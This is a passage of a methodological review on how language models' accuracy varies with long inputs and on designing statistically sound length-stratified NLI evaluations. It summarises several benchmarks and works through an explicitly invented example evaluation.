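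*LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on four kinds of task with inputs of roughly 100,000 tokens. When the model read the text directly, it solved between 44% and 94% of the problems, depending on the kind of task. There are no shorter versions of the tasks, so these scores do not show how much length affected accuracy.

In one of the four tasks, a model must find the 15 memos out of 700 that conflict with what other memos imply together. For example, one memo says that Ms. Lee teaches Algebra 101 and another that she is assigned to Monday at 9 a.m., which contradicts a third memo that puts the course's teacher on Friday afternoon. GPT-5.6 Sol found the exact set in 44% of cases when it read all the memos at once, and in every case when it used software that let it open files and run its own programs on them. The model could therefore make the necessary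 inferences, and its failures came from trying to make them all in a single reading. Another task required finding people who met several conditions, and the model had to interpret loosely worded evidence about their habits. On that task, the same software lowered its score from 58% to 42%.

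## LURCH: how much evidence, how scattered, how many steps

Padding experiments vary only length, but real documents also differ in how much of the text a reader needs to answer a question, how far apart the needed parts are, and how many steps lead from them to the answer. *Beyond Context Length*, published in October 2026, measures these three properties for LURCH, its collection of 6,550 questions about texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. The researchers tested two proprietary models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and two with downloadable weights, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-4B.

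Two of the three ideas come from Goldman, Jacovi and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Really Long Context if All You Need Is Retrieval?*, who object to grouping very different tasks together just because their inputs are long. They call the amount of information a task requires its scope, and the difficulty of finding that information its dispersion. Finding New York City's population in its Wikipedia article has small scope and low dispersion. Counting the syllables in the article has large scope, because it requires every word, but low dispersion. Working out whether the mayor was elected before or after Hurricane Sandy requires at least two separate passages, so it has higher dispersion. Goldman and colleagues deliberately did not give a formula for either term.

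### The three measures

LURCH defines scope and dispersion by the position of the evidence. Let L be the length of the text in tokens, S the number of evidence tokens, and H the number of tokens from the first evidence token to the last, counting both.

Scope = S / L

Dispersion = (H − S) / (L − S)

Scope is the share of the text that is evidence. Dispersion is the share of the remaining text that lies between the first and last pieces of evidence. It is 0 when the evidence forms a single block and 1 when the evidence includes both the first and last tokens of the text.

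Suppose a text has 4,000 tokens, with evidence at tokens 100 to 139 and 3,100 to 3,159. The two pieces have 40 and 60 tokens, so the scope is 100/4,000, or 2.5%. They span 3,159 − 100 + 1 = 3,060 tokens, of which 2,960 are not evidence. The whole text has 3,900 tokens that are not evidence, so the dispersion is 2,960/3,900, or about 0.76. Other arrangements of 100 evidence tokens have the same scope:

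| Evidence in a 4,000-token text | Scope | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|
| tokens 100–139 and 3,100–3,159 | 2.5% | 0.76 |
| tokens 100–139 and 200–259 | 2.5% | 0.02 |
| tokens 100–199 | 2.5% | 0 |
| tokens 100–189 and 3,150–3,159 | 2.5% | 0.76 |
| ten pieces of 10 tokens, evenly spaced from 100 to 3,159 | 2.5% | 0.76 |

The last two rows show a weakness of the formula. It uses only the positions of the first and last pieces of evidence, so one distant sentence counts as much as evidence scattered throughout the text. The formula also leaves out part of what Goldman and colleagues meant by dispersion, including how obscure the wording is and how often the information is repeated.

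The third measure, reasoning depth, is the number of steps in the longest chain from the evidence to the answer, where each step depends on the one before. To decide which of two films came out first, a reader looks up two release years and compares them. The lookups don't depend on each other, so they count as one step, and the comparison is the second, which gives a depth of two. The freezer documents have depth two for the same reason. Looking up ten release years instead of two would increase the scope but not the depth.

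### Where the questions and the evidence come from

The researchers took the questions from 17 existing sources, but 71% come from just three: DocFinQA (financial reports), HotpotQA with full Wikipedia articles added, and SciTrek (counting and comparing across scientific articles). They removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Pro could answer without the text.

Some sources came with the evidence already marked. For the others, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out possibly relevant passages, and the researchers expanded each one to its full paragraph or table. Gemini 3.7 Flash then answered each question three times from this evidence alone, and the researchers kept the question only if all three answers were correct.

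The median text in LURCH has 103,000 tokens, and the median scope is 0.66%. Only 11% of questions have all their evidence in one block, and 65% have a depth of two or more.

### What the regression found

The researchers fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how the score changes with one property while the others stay the same:

expected score = σ(a + b + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃ + β₄x₄), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

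Here a is a baseline for the source of the question, since some sources are harder than others, and b is a baseline for the model. The four x values are length, scope, dispersion and depth on a logarithmic scale, and each β is the weight of one of these properties. The function σ keeps the result between zero and one.

The weights are hard to interpret, so the researchers converted them into percentage points. For each source, they compared the predicted scores at a property's lower and upper quartiles, then averaged over all questions. Eight sources have the same depth at both quartiles and count as zero in the depth average, so the table also gives results for the other nine.

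| Property | Change in score, all sources | 95% interval | Change in score, nine sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | −1.66 | −2.49 to −0.83 | −2.12 |
| Scope | −2.14 | −3.07 to −1.20 | −2.72 |
| Dispersion | −1.10 | −1.84 to −0.36 | −0.77 |
| Depth | −1.60 | −2.35 to −0.85 | −3.02 |

All four properties are associated with lower scores. Scope is the least consistent across models. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, a larger scope was associated with a score 1.55 points higher. The selection of questions may have contributed to this. A closely related model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had already screened out many of the questions it could not answer from the evidence, and these may have included the hardest large-scope questions.

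Scope is the proportion of a text that is evidence, so the regression's length effect, which holds scope constant, describes texts in which the evidence grows with length. At a scope of 0.66%, a 60,000-token text contains about 400 tokens of evidence and a 120,000-token text about 800. Padding adds no evidence, so it lowers scope. Since a smaller scope goes with higher scores, the regression predicts a smaller loss from padding than from the same increase in length at constant scope.

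#### Length costs more when evidence is scattered

In a second set of regressions, the researchers let the effect of length vary with each of the other properties. The table shows the change in score when length rises from the lower to the upper quartile.

| Property | Change when the property is low | Change when the property is high |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | −0.75 | −1.64 |
| Dispersion | −1.13 | −2.01 |
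| Depth | −1.16 | −1.82 |

The same increase in length lowers accuracy by 1.13 points when the evidence is close together and by 2.01 points when it is scattered. The difference of 0.88 points has a 95% interval of 0.32 to 1.45, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The interval for depth includes zero.

### How large the effects are

According to the abstract, performance "degrades sharply" with length when evidence is dispersed and stays relatively stable when it is localized. These estimates don't support such a strong contrast. The models averaged about 85%, or roughly 15 errors per hundred questions. Increasing length from the lower to the upper quartile adds about two errors per hundred when the evidence is dispersed and about one when it is localized. The losses between the shortest and longest texts would be larger, since the quartiles span only the middle half of the texts.

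The properties also do little to predict which questions a model gets wrong. On held-out questions, adding length to a regression that already included the source and the model reduced prediction error by less than 0.1%, and adding the other three properties reduced it by another 0.58%. The three properties therefore predict scores better than length does, but most of what makes a question hard remains unexplained.

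Score differences are larger when several properties coincide. Questions in the lowest third for both scope and dispersion scored 3.6 points above average for their source and model, and those in the highest third for both scored 2.9 points below. According to the abstract, questions with moderately high values on all three properties are harder than questions with one extreme value. The first group scored 5.4 points below average and the second 2.8 points below, but the first has only 164 questions and the two intervals overlap widely. Questions with both high dispersion and high depth did worst, at 8 points below average, but 62% of them came from SciTrek. Among questions with high dispersion, the gap between the deepest and shallowest thirds shrinks from 6.7 points to 0.8 when SciTrek is excluded.

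#### Observational data and model-made labels

The researchers describe their analysis as observational. They did not move the evidence apart or add steps to a question, so questions with scattered evidence may be harder for some other reason, such as the kind of calculation they require.

The measurements are also uncertain. The model's instructions for finding evidence were to include any sentence that was "even tangentially related". One such sentence far from the real evidence can raise dispersion from near zero to near one. Expanding a single table cell to the whole table also increases scope.

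Depth is even harder to measure. Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra each broke down the reasoning for every question. Their depths matched for 65.6% of questions and rarely differed by more than one step. In the cancelled-drama hypothesis from ConTRoL, for example, one annotator might first calculate that three shows were cancelled and then compare that number with the two news magazines, for a depth of three. Another might treat both as one inference, for a depth of two. Two people compared the models' breakdowns for 20 questions where the depths differed, and one of them found both breakdowns acceptable for 18 of the questions. The published results use only Gemini's breakdowns.

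Random errors in a measure usually make its association with the score look weaker, so the true effects of dispersion and depth could be larger than the estimates.

### Evidence from other studies

In *DocScope*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people, rather than a model, mark the pages that contain the evidence. Their 1,124 questions concern 273 documents that average 51 pages, or about 25,000 tokens of text. Accuracy generally fell as the number of evidence pages rose, but it fell more clearly as the gaps between those pages widened and as the pages formed more separate clusters. Whether the evidence came early or late in the document made no clear difference. The results for gaps and clusters support LURCH's finding on dispersion with measures that don't depend only on the outermost pieces of evidence, though the data are again observational.

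Feng and colleagues also gave models only the evidence pages, which raised accuracy by 4.1 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by 11.6 for an older open model, Qwen3-VL-235B. The rest of the document therefore accounted for only a small part of the stronger model's errors. Writing out the relevant facts from those pages helped more, because the models often misread tables and charts.

Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025) controlled both the number of steps and the excerpt length in *NovelHopQA*. They had GPT-4o write questions that draw on one to four paragraphs of a novel, and placed those paragraphs in excerpts of 64,000, 96,000 or 128,000 tokens. The table gives the average accuracy of seven models.

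| Paragraphs needed | 64,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.35% | 81.73% | 4.62 |
| 2 | 79.54% | 73.53% | 6.01 |
| 3 | 77.13% | 71.98% | 5.15 |
| 4 | 73.76% | 68.90% | 4.86 |

Going from one paragraph to four lowered scores by about 12.6 points at 64,000 tokens, and doubling the length lowered them by about five. The drop from added length did not keep growing with the number of paragraphs, which fits LURCH's inconclusive result for depth.

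Gupta and colleagues kept only questions that all seven models answered correctly when given only the needed paragraphs. The lower scores on four-paragraph questions therefore cannot come mainly from the difficulty of the reasoning. The models could do the reasoning but often failed when the paragraphs were part of a long excerpt. However, the experiment doesn't separate the three LURCH properties, because each added paragraph increases the number of steps, the scope and usually the dispersion.

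### PredicateLongBench: the same length with different surroundings

*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, from July 2026, changes one source of difficulty at a time. In its main task, a model receives a list of about 26,000 random eight-letter strings (128,000 tokens) and has to find five consecutive strings in alphabetical order. A harder version adds eight decoys, each a sequence of five strings with one pair in the wrong order. The decoys are either scattered through the list or grouped with the correct sequence. The researchers also ran the task on words from real documents, where the correct sequence has six to ten words.

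The table shows accuracy with the models' high reasoning settings, on 100 lists per row.

| List | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings, no decoys | 97% | 62% | 43% |
| Random strings, scattered decoys | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| Random strings, grouped decoys | 98% | 70% | 64% |
| Real words, no decoys | 61% | 36% | 6% |
| Real words, scattered decoys | 49% | 36% | 11% |
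| Real words, grouped decoys | 93% | 68% | 56% |

With random strings, scattering the decoys made the task almost impossible, while the same decoys in one place did no harm. Length cannot explain this difference. Neither can LURCH's measures, because the correct sequence is always a single short block, with tiny scope and zero dispersion in every row. The rows differ in how many places a model has to check and reject, as with the similar sentences that Sileo used for padding.

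The collapse does not occur with real words, where scattered decoys lowered Opus 4.6's score by 12 points but did not lower the other two models' scores. Real text already contains many near misses, so eight more may make little difference. Grouping still helped a great deal with real words, probably because a cluster of nearly sorted words is easy to notice.

Another version used shorter strings to fit 60,000 items into the same 128,000 tokens. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 92% to 10%, although it could write up to 128,000 tokens in both cases. Token count therefore does not fully measure how much a model has to search.

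Opus 4.6's accuracy on random strings fell from 97% to 23% when it was asked for the longest sorted sequence instead of any sorted sequence of five. A model has to check the whole list to be sure it has found the longest sequence.

Many failures occurred because models reached their limit of 16,000 output tokens. With a higher limit, GPT-5.4's score on the basic task rose from 62% to 92%, so the low scores partly reflect the output limit. The models also had to search a list of words, which has no meaning that could guide the search.

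### What carries over to NLI

LURCH's definitions apply to any premise with marked evidence. A ContractNLI pair usually has one or two evidence spans of about 30 tokens each, and the average contract has 2,254 tokens, so the scope is about 1.3 to 2.6%. This is somewhat above LURCH's median of 0.66%. But LURCH's texts are so much longer that 0.66% of a median-length text is almost 700 tokens, more than ten times as much evidence as in a typical contract pair.

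The sizes of LURCH's effects cannot be assumed to hold for shorter texts. Even the shortest LURCH texts are about 14 times as long as an average ContractNLI contract, and the data do not show whether the same relationships hold at 2,000 or 4,000 tokens. If they did, existing NLI test sets would be too small to detect them. For a model that is right 85% of the time, comparing accuracy on two halves of ContractNLI's 2,091 test pairs has a margin of error of about three percentage points, which is larger than any of LURCH's effects across all sources.

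The tasks also differ in that LURCH's questions all have answers in the text, with no equivalent of the neutral label. Neutral pairs make up 43.2% of ContractNLI's test set (Nayakanti, Gupta and colleagues, 2026, *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence*). These pairs have no marked evidence, so their scope, dispersion and depth are undefined. Yet they may require the most reading, because a reader has to check that no clause settles the hypothesis. In that respect they resemble PredicateLongBench's search for the longest sequence.

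NLI labels are also easier to guess than most of LURCH's answers. Nayakanti and colleagues found that predicting each ContractNLI label from the hypothesis alone gives 65.9% accuracy. Label accuracy can also be a poor measure of how well models find evidence. GPT-5.2 labeled 80.8% of pairs correctly and Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, 74.7%, but the passages they cited matched the human-marked evidence equally well (F1 of 0.493).

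The four models still averaged about 77% on the 357 LURCH questions that were above the median for their source in scope, dispersion and depth. Most of these questions have no answer options to guess from. A model that used only one sentence of a 100,000-token text could hardly score that well, unless many of the questions need much less evidence than the annotations indicate. They may, because the researchers did not check that every marked passage was necessary, and Min and colleagues had found that one paragraph was enough for many HotpotQA questions.

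## Designing and reading a length-stratified evaluation

A length-stratified evaluation reports scores separately for groups of premises sorted by length. Existing NLI test sets are too small to detect effects like those in LURCH, and larger differences between short and long premises can come from chance, the mix of labels or the questions. How much researchers can learn from the scores depends mostly on decisions they make before testing a model.

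### Length groups

Premise length is best measured in tokens, using the tested model's tokenizer, because the model's input limit is also in tokens. Reporting word counts as well makes the results comparable with other studies. If the evaluation covers several models, grouping premises by word count keeps the same examples in each group for every model.

The length axis should mark the point at which a premise no longer fits into the input. That point should also be a boundary between length groups, so that no group mixes complete premises with truncated ones.

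Researchers should set the other boundaries before they see any scores. Altman (1991), in *Categorising continuous variables*, criticized a medical study for deriving its boundary from the data. Altman considered three equal-sized groups reasonable because three or more groups can reveal a nonlinear trend. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)* warns in particular against trying several boundaries and keeping the one with the smallest P value.

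Grouping also discards information, since premises of 600 and 1,900 tokens may count as the same length. According to *Categorisation of continuous risk factors in epidemiological publications*, an analysis that keeps the exact values is usually more efficient if the assumed curve fits. The LURCH regression kept them by using the logarithm of length. But a smooth curve would hide a sudden drop in accuracy at the input limit, so it is worth reporting both grouped results and a regression.

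An overall average can't replace separate scores for each length group. In *100-LongBench*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested five methods for handling long inputs on an older benchmark and found that each method's average was close to its score at the most common text length.

For each group, the report should give the number of pairs and the number of distinct premises, which can be very different. Bruno and Roth count 7,191 training pairs in ContractNLI but only 423 contracts.

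### How many examples each group needs

If a model labels a share p of n independent examples correctly, the standard error and the usual 95% interval are:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

95% interval = p ± 1.96 × SE

At 40% accuracy on 30 examples, the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 30) = 0.089, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 22% to 58%. The true accuracy could be worse than guessing among three labels or nearly as good as BART's overall score on ConTRoL.

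Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this formula for model evaluations in general. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that it is unreliable for small test sets. In their simulations with 100 examples, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets all 30 examples right, the formula even gives an interval of zero width. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which with z = 1.96 is:

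(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 12 correct answers out of 30, the Wilson interval runs from 25% to 58%, close to what the normal approximation gives. For 30 out of 30, the Wilson interval runs from 89% to 100%, which is much more sensible than the zero-width interval from the normal approximation. Length groups are often small, so the Wilson interval is the safer default.

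Comparing two groups takes more examples than many published evaluations have. The calculation needs a power, which is the probability of detecting a real difference. Select Statistics, a consultancy with an online sample-size calculator, gives this formula for two independent groups:

n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% false-positive rate and 0.84 to 80% power. To tell 65% accuracy from 55%, each group needs (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2275 + 0.2475) / 0.01, or about 370 examples. MRC CBU's table *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power* gives similar numbers for the nearest cases: 389 for 50% against 60%, and 358 for 60% against 70%.

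The number of examples needed in each length group depends heavily on the size of the accuracy difference. Detecting a fall from 65% to 40%, like the one reported for ConTRoL, takes only about 59 examples per group, while detecting a fall from 65% to 60% takes nearly 1,500.

Language models can also answer the same question differently each time. Asking each question several times and averaging the scores reduces this noise. Miller gives an example in which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Compared with one answer per question, two answers reduce the variance of the overall score by a third, and four reduce it by half. More repeats can't reduce it by more than two thirds in this example. The remaining variance comes from the choice of questions, so repeated answers do not count as extra examples.

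### Several hypotheses on one passage

These formulas assume that every pair is independent. If four hypotheses share a passage and the model misunderstands that passage, it may get all four wrong. Four such pairs contain less information than four pairs on different passages, so the ordinary interval is too narrow. Miller's clustered standard error corrects for this:

SE(clustered) = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

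Here sᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and s̄ is the overall accuracy. The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different hypotheses about the same passage. If a model tends to get hypotheses about the same passage right or wrong together, the sum is positive and the interval widens.

To plan an evaluation, researchers need to estimate this effect in advance. The usual tool is the design effect:

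design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

In this formula, m is the number of hypotheses per passage and ρ measures how similar the results are within a passage, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Multiplying the sample size by the design effect gives the number of pairs needed. With four hypotheses per passage and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1.3, so the 370 examples become about 480 pairs on 120 passages. With a ρ of 0.5, they become about 930 pairs on 230 passages.

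Miller's measurements on two reading tests give an idea of what values of ρ to expect. On RACE-H, the high-school part of RACE, the clustered standard error was 1.10 times the ordinary one. With about 3.3 questions per passage, that implies a ρ of roughly 0.1. On DROP, which has about 16 questions per passage, the clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, which implies a ρ of about 0.5.

Adding more hypotheses to the same passages soon stops helping. However many hypotheses a passage has, it gives no more information than 1/ρ independent examples, or ten if ρ is 0.1. ContractNLI has 17 hypotheses per contract, so its 2,091 test pairs come from 123 contracts. If ρ were 0.1 there too, the difference in accuracy between the shorter and longer halves of the contracts would have a margin of error of about five points. Ignoring the clustering would give a margin of three.

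The longest group often has the fewest passages, and with few passages the clustered formula can fail too. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew sets of 100 mathematical problems from different numbers of templates. The standard deviation of the score between sets was 2.7 points with 100 templates and 9.2 with ten. With ten templates, the ordinary 95% interval contained the true score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates, a common way to allow for clustering, raised this only to 85%.

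Qiu raised the figure to 93% by estimating ρ from other data and multiplying the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. Problems from one template are nearly copies of each other (ρ was 0.74), so the effect should be smaller for hypotheses about one document. The method still suits a length group with a dozen passages. Researchers could estimate ρ from earlier results on similar passages, and Qiu's results suggest using at least 15 sources for that estimate.

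### The same hypothesis at two lengths

Some experiments test the same hypotheses twice, as LawngNLI does with excerpts and full opinions. A hard hypothesis is then hard in both conditions, so comparing the results item by item removes much of the noise. The standard test for this is McNemar's, which uses only the items where the two conditions disagree. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives the version with a correction for small numbers:

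χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Here b is the number of items the model gets right only in the first condition, and c is the number it gets right only in the second. A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) illustrates the test with two methods tried on the same 20 problems. Both methods are right on seven problems and both are wrong on four. Only the new method is right on eight, and only the old one is right on one. The test uses only these nine disagreements. If the methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 1 would occur about 4% of the time. With so few disagreements, this exact calculation is preferable to the formula.

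Even with pairing, small test sets can't reliably detect small effects. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) consider two models that agree on 90% of 500 examples and differ by two points in accuracy. McNemar's test would detect the difference only about a quarter of the time. When it did, the observed difference would be nearly twice the true one on average, because only exaggerated differences reach significance at that sample size. With 2,000 examples, the test would detect the difference almost 80% of the time.

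McNemar's test also assumes independent items. When several hypotheses share a passage, researchers can apply the clustered formula to the per-item differences between conditions. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for paired and clustered comparisons.

Researchers may also want to show that two scores are equal, for example that a model does as well with one sentence as with the whole premise. A non-significant difference doesn't establish this, since the sample may be too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) sets the largest difference that counts as negligible in advance. Researchers can then claim equality only if the whole interval for the difference is within that bound. This takes many examples. If two conditions have the same score on 150 items but disagree on 30 of them, the interval still extends seven points either way.

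### Baselines, label balance and metrics

Each length group needs its own label counts, majority-label score and hypothesis-only baseline. If 34% of the pairs with short premises and 50% of those with long premises are neutral, a model that always answers neutral scores 16 points higher on the long ones.

A measure of relative loss can make models with different baselines easier to compare, but it has to take guessing into account. Yang and colleagues average a model's scores at 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens as its base ability, and then define its LongScore at a greater length l as:

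LongScore = (score at l − base ability) / base ability

On their benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B averaged higher than Llama 3.1-8B on long texts (39.8 against 36.3). But Qwen lost 31% of its base ability and Llama lost 17%, so length reduced Llama's performance less.

For NLI, this formula would understate the loss. A model whose accuracy falls from 60% to 45% on three balanced labels loses a quarter of its score. But guessing gives 33%, so the model's advantage over guessing shrinks from 27 points to 12, a loss of more than half. Subtracting each group's baseline before calculating the loss avoids this problem.

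#### How F1 can fall when the model does not change

F1 on the entailment label depends on how common entailment is. Suppose a model recognizes 80% of entailed pairs and wrongly labels 10% of the others as entailed, regardless of premise length. The test set has 1,000 pairs with short premises, half of them entailed, and 1,000 pairs with long premises, a tenth of them entailed.

| | Short premises | Long premises |
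|---|---|---|
| Entailed pairs | 500 | 100 |
| Entailed pairs that the model accepts | 400 | 80 |
| Other pairs that it wrongly accepts | 50 | 90 |
| Precision | 88.9% | 47.1% |
| Recall | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| F1 | 84.2 | 59.3 |
| Accuracy | 85.0% | 89.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 85.0% | 85.0% |

F1 falls by 25 points and accuracy rises by four, although the model classifies both kinds of pair as well as before. Balanced accuracy, the average of the recalls, stays the same, so it is the better main score to report, with the recall for each label, when the label mix varies with length.

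F1 also needs a different method for calculating error bars, since it is not an average over examples. For two labels, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a simulation that counts the four possible outcomes (right and wrong acceptances, right and wrong rejections), draws thousands of plausible sets of true rates from those counts, and calculates F1 for each set. To compare two conditions on the same items, Card and colleagues suggest randomly swapping the two answers to each item, and repeating this thousands of times, to see how large a difference in F1 chance alone would produce.

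A model may favor one answer more as passages get longer, even when the test set is balanced. On FLenQA, Levy and colleagues found that some models increasingly favored one answer, typically "false", as the text grew. A table of correct labels against the model's labels for each length group would show such a shift. Refusals and answers in the wrong format should have their own column.

#### Human scores

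Human scores by length indicate whether longer premises come with harder questions or less reliable labels. In LawngNLI, two crowd workers chose the same label for 75.8% of the excerpts and 76.1% of the full opinions, so the longer text didn't make them disagree more often. Having people read long documents is expensive, but even a small sample can reveal a large drop in accuracy. At 87% accuracy, 60 pairs per length group give a margin of error of about nine points.

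### Seven versions of each premise

Scores by length can show where accuracy falls but rarely why. To find the cause, researchers can test the same hypotheses with different versions of the premise. People must first mark the evidence and record how many sentences the label depends on.

| Version | What the model receives | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Full premise | the whole document | whether it fits within the input limit |
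| Truncated premise | the first part, up to a fixed number of tokens | how often the evidence is in that part |
| Oracle evidence | only the marked sentences | whether people can still decide the label |
| Retrieved paragraphs | the paragraphs that a search ranks highest | how often they contain all the evidence |
| Evidence with padding | the marked sentences among unrelated paragraphs | whether the padding changes the correct label |
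| Best single sentence | the marked sentence that is most informative on its own | a way of choosing it that does not use the answer key |
| Necessary sentence removed | the premise without one sentence that the label depends on | whether the correct label is now neutral |

Testing on truncated documents is useful even when the model can read them in full. If the model scores the same with the first 1,000 tokens as with all 8,000, it gains nothing from the rest.

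Padding should match the original document in length and leave the evidence in the same positions. Yang and colleagues pad with other documents from the same domain, which is more realistic than padding with a novel or blank spaces. In NLI, however, a clause from another contract may contradict the hypothesis. Changing the names in the padding helps, but people should also check a sample of it.

The best single sentence must be chosen without checking which sentences produce the right label. Otherwise, a premise of 80 sentences gives a model 80 chances to be right by luck. People can choose the sentence beforehand, or it can be the one with the model's strongest score for either entailment or contradiction.

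If the evidence is exactly two sentences, removing one from the oracle evidence leaves a single sentence, so the last two versions would be nearly identical. Removing the sentence from the full premise is more informative. The checks are the same as in the deletion test suggested for ContractNLI. People confirm the new label, and a second run removes an irrelevant sentence instead.

Neutral pairs have no marked evidence, so they can appear only in the full, truncated and retrieved versions. Leaving them out of the other comparisons would favor a model that rarely answers neutral. The pairs with a necessary sentence removed partly solve this problem, since their correct label is neutral.

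Items that a model can answer from memory are another problem. *Beyond Context Length* and *100-LongBench* both exclude questions that a model answers correctly without the text. In NLI, a model guessing among three labels without the premise would get a third of the items right by luck, and excluding those would artificially lower the scores. It is better to exclude only items that a model gets right several times in a row without the premise, or to keep every item and report the hypothesis-only baseline.

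### What different patterns of results mean

The table lists patterns that researchers may find in the long group. Most of them narrow down the possible causes without settling on one.

| Pattern | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| Full score low, oracle score high | The model can judge the evidence but does not find it, or other text interferes. |
| Full and oracle scores both low | The inference, the subject matter or the labels are the problem, more than length. |
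| Full score low only where evidence is beyond the input limit | Truncation causes the errors. |
| Truncated score equal to full score, oracle score higher | The model makes little use of the later text. |
| Padded score well below oracle score | Added text lowers accuracy even when it is unrelated. |
| Padded score high, full score low | Passages in the document that resemble the evidence mislead the model. |
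| Retrieved score close to oracle score, full score low | The model needs help finding the evidence, and the search provides it. |
| Single-sentence score equal to full score on items that need two sentences | The model may be using a sentence-level shortcut, unless both scores are at the baseline. |
| Answer unchanged after a necessary sentence is removed | The model relied on the remaining text, cues in the hypothesis or outside knowledge. |
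| All scores close to the hypothesis-only baseline | The model is not using the premise. |

The shortcut pattern is meaningful only on items that need at least two sentences. Even on those items, equal scores can come from different answers to individual items, so the removal test is also needed.

### An invented evaluation from start to finish

Suppose researchers want to test a language model on company reports. The model accepts 32,000 tokens and the longest report has 8,000, so every report fits. The researchers set length boundaries at 500 and 2,000 tokens and want to be able to detect a fall in accuracy from 65% to 55%.

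Each report has three hypotheses, one for each label. A small earlier test suggested a ρ of about 0.1, which gives a design effect of 1.2 and raises the 372 examples per group to 447. The researchers collect 150 reports, or 450 pairs, for each group. For every report, one of the two non-neutral hypotheses depends on one sentence and the other on two separate sentences.

The intervals below allow for clustering. The human scores are from 60 pairs per group, and the last column combines entailments and contradictions.

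| Premise length | Accuracy | Hypothesis only | People | Correct on neutral pairs | Correct on other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 500 tokens (385 words) | 84.0% ± 3.7 | 42.0% | 93% | 88% | 82% |
| 501–2,000 tokens (1,540 words) | 78.0% ± 4.2 | 41.3% | 92% | 88% | 73% |
| 2,001–8,000 tokens (6,150 words) | 66.0% ± 4.8 | 42.7% | 90% | 90% | 54% |

Accuracy falls by 18 points from the shortest to the longest group, with a margin of error of six points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Neither is truncation, since every report fits within the model's input limit. The label mix is the same in each group and the hypothesis-only baseline's accuracy hardly changes, so differences in the labels or hypotheses are unlikely to explain the drop.

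Accuracy falls only on entailments and contradictions. On long reports, the model still recognizes neutral pairs but misses nearly half of the others. It may be failing to find the evidence or failing to combine it. To find out which, the researchers run the other versions on the long reports, with 150 non-neutral pairs of each kind.

| Version | One sentence needed | Two sentences needed |
|---|---|---|
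| Hypothesis only | 30% | 30% |
| First 1,000 tokens | 38% | 22% |
| Full premise | 64% | 44% |
| Five retrieved paragraphs | 82% | 54% |
| Evidence with padding | 84% | 70% |
| Oracle evidence | 88% | 78% |
| Best single sentence | 88% | 28% |

Some scores are below the hypothesis-only baseline because a model that receives a text without the necessary evidence will often answer neutral.

#### Are the long reports' questions harder?

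On short reports, the model labels 74% of the two-sentence pairs correctly with the full premise and 80% with the oracle evidence. On long reports, it scores 44% and 78%. The full-premise score falls by 30 points and the oracle score by two, so harder questions probably explain little of the full-premise drop. But the oracle comparison has a margin of error of nine points, so the questions on long reports could still be moderately harder.

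#### Three planned comparisons

The researchers planned three comparisons on the two-sentence pairs from long reports. Each report supplies only one such pair, so the items are independent and McNemar's test applies directly.

| Comparison | Right only in the first | Right only in the second | χ² | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle evidence and full premise | 60 | 9 | 36.2 | below 0.001 |
| Full premise and best single sentence | 36 | 12 | 11.0 | 0.001 |
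| Oracle evidence and evidence with padding | 21 | 9 | 4.0 | 0.045 |

Running several tests makes a false positive more likely, so the researchers use the Holm correction, as the LURCH study did. With three tests, the smallest P value must be below 0.05/3, the next below 0.05/2 and the largest below 0.05. All three differences pass, the last one narrowly. A test for two independent groups would have given that last difference a P value of about 0.11, which is not significant, because such a test doesn't account for the items being the same.

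#### Finding the evidence

Padding with unrelated text lowers accuracy from 78% to 70%. Accuracy falls another 26 points when the rest of the passage comes from the report itself, which contains similar figures for other years and divisions that the model could mistake for the evidence.

The search helps much more when one sentence is needed than when two are. The five paragraphs it retrieves include both necessary sentences for only 90 of the 150 two-sentence pairs. The model labels 69 of those 90 correctly (77%, about the same as with the oracle evidence), but only 12 of the other 60. So the model can usually combine both sentences when they appear among a few paragraphs. The 90 pairs may be somewhat easier than the rest, though, because the search favors evidence that shares words with the hypothesis.

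#### Testing for the shortcut

On two-sentence pairs, the model scores 16 points higher when given the full premise than when given only the best single sentence. A model that always relied on one sentence should not gain that much, unless it often used a different sentence from the one the researchers chose.

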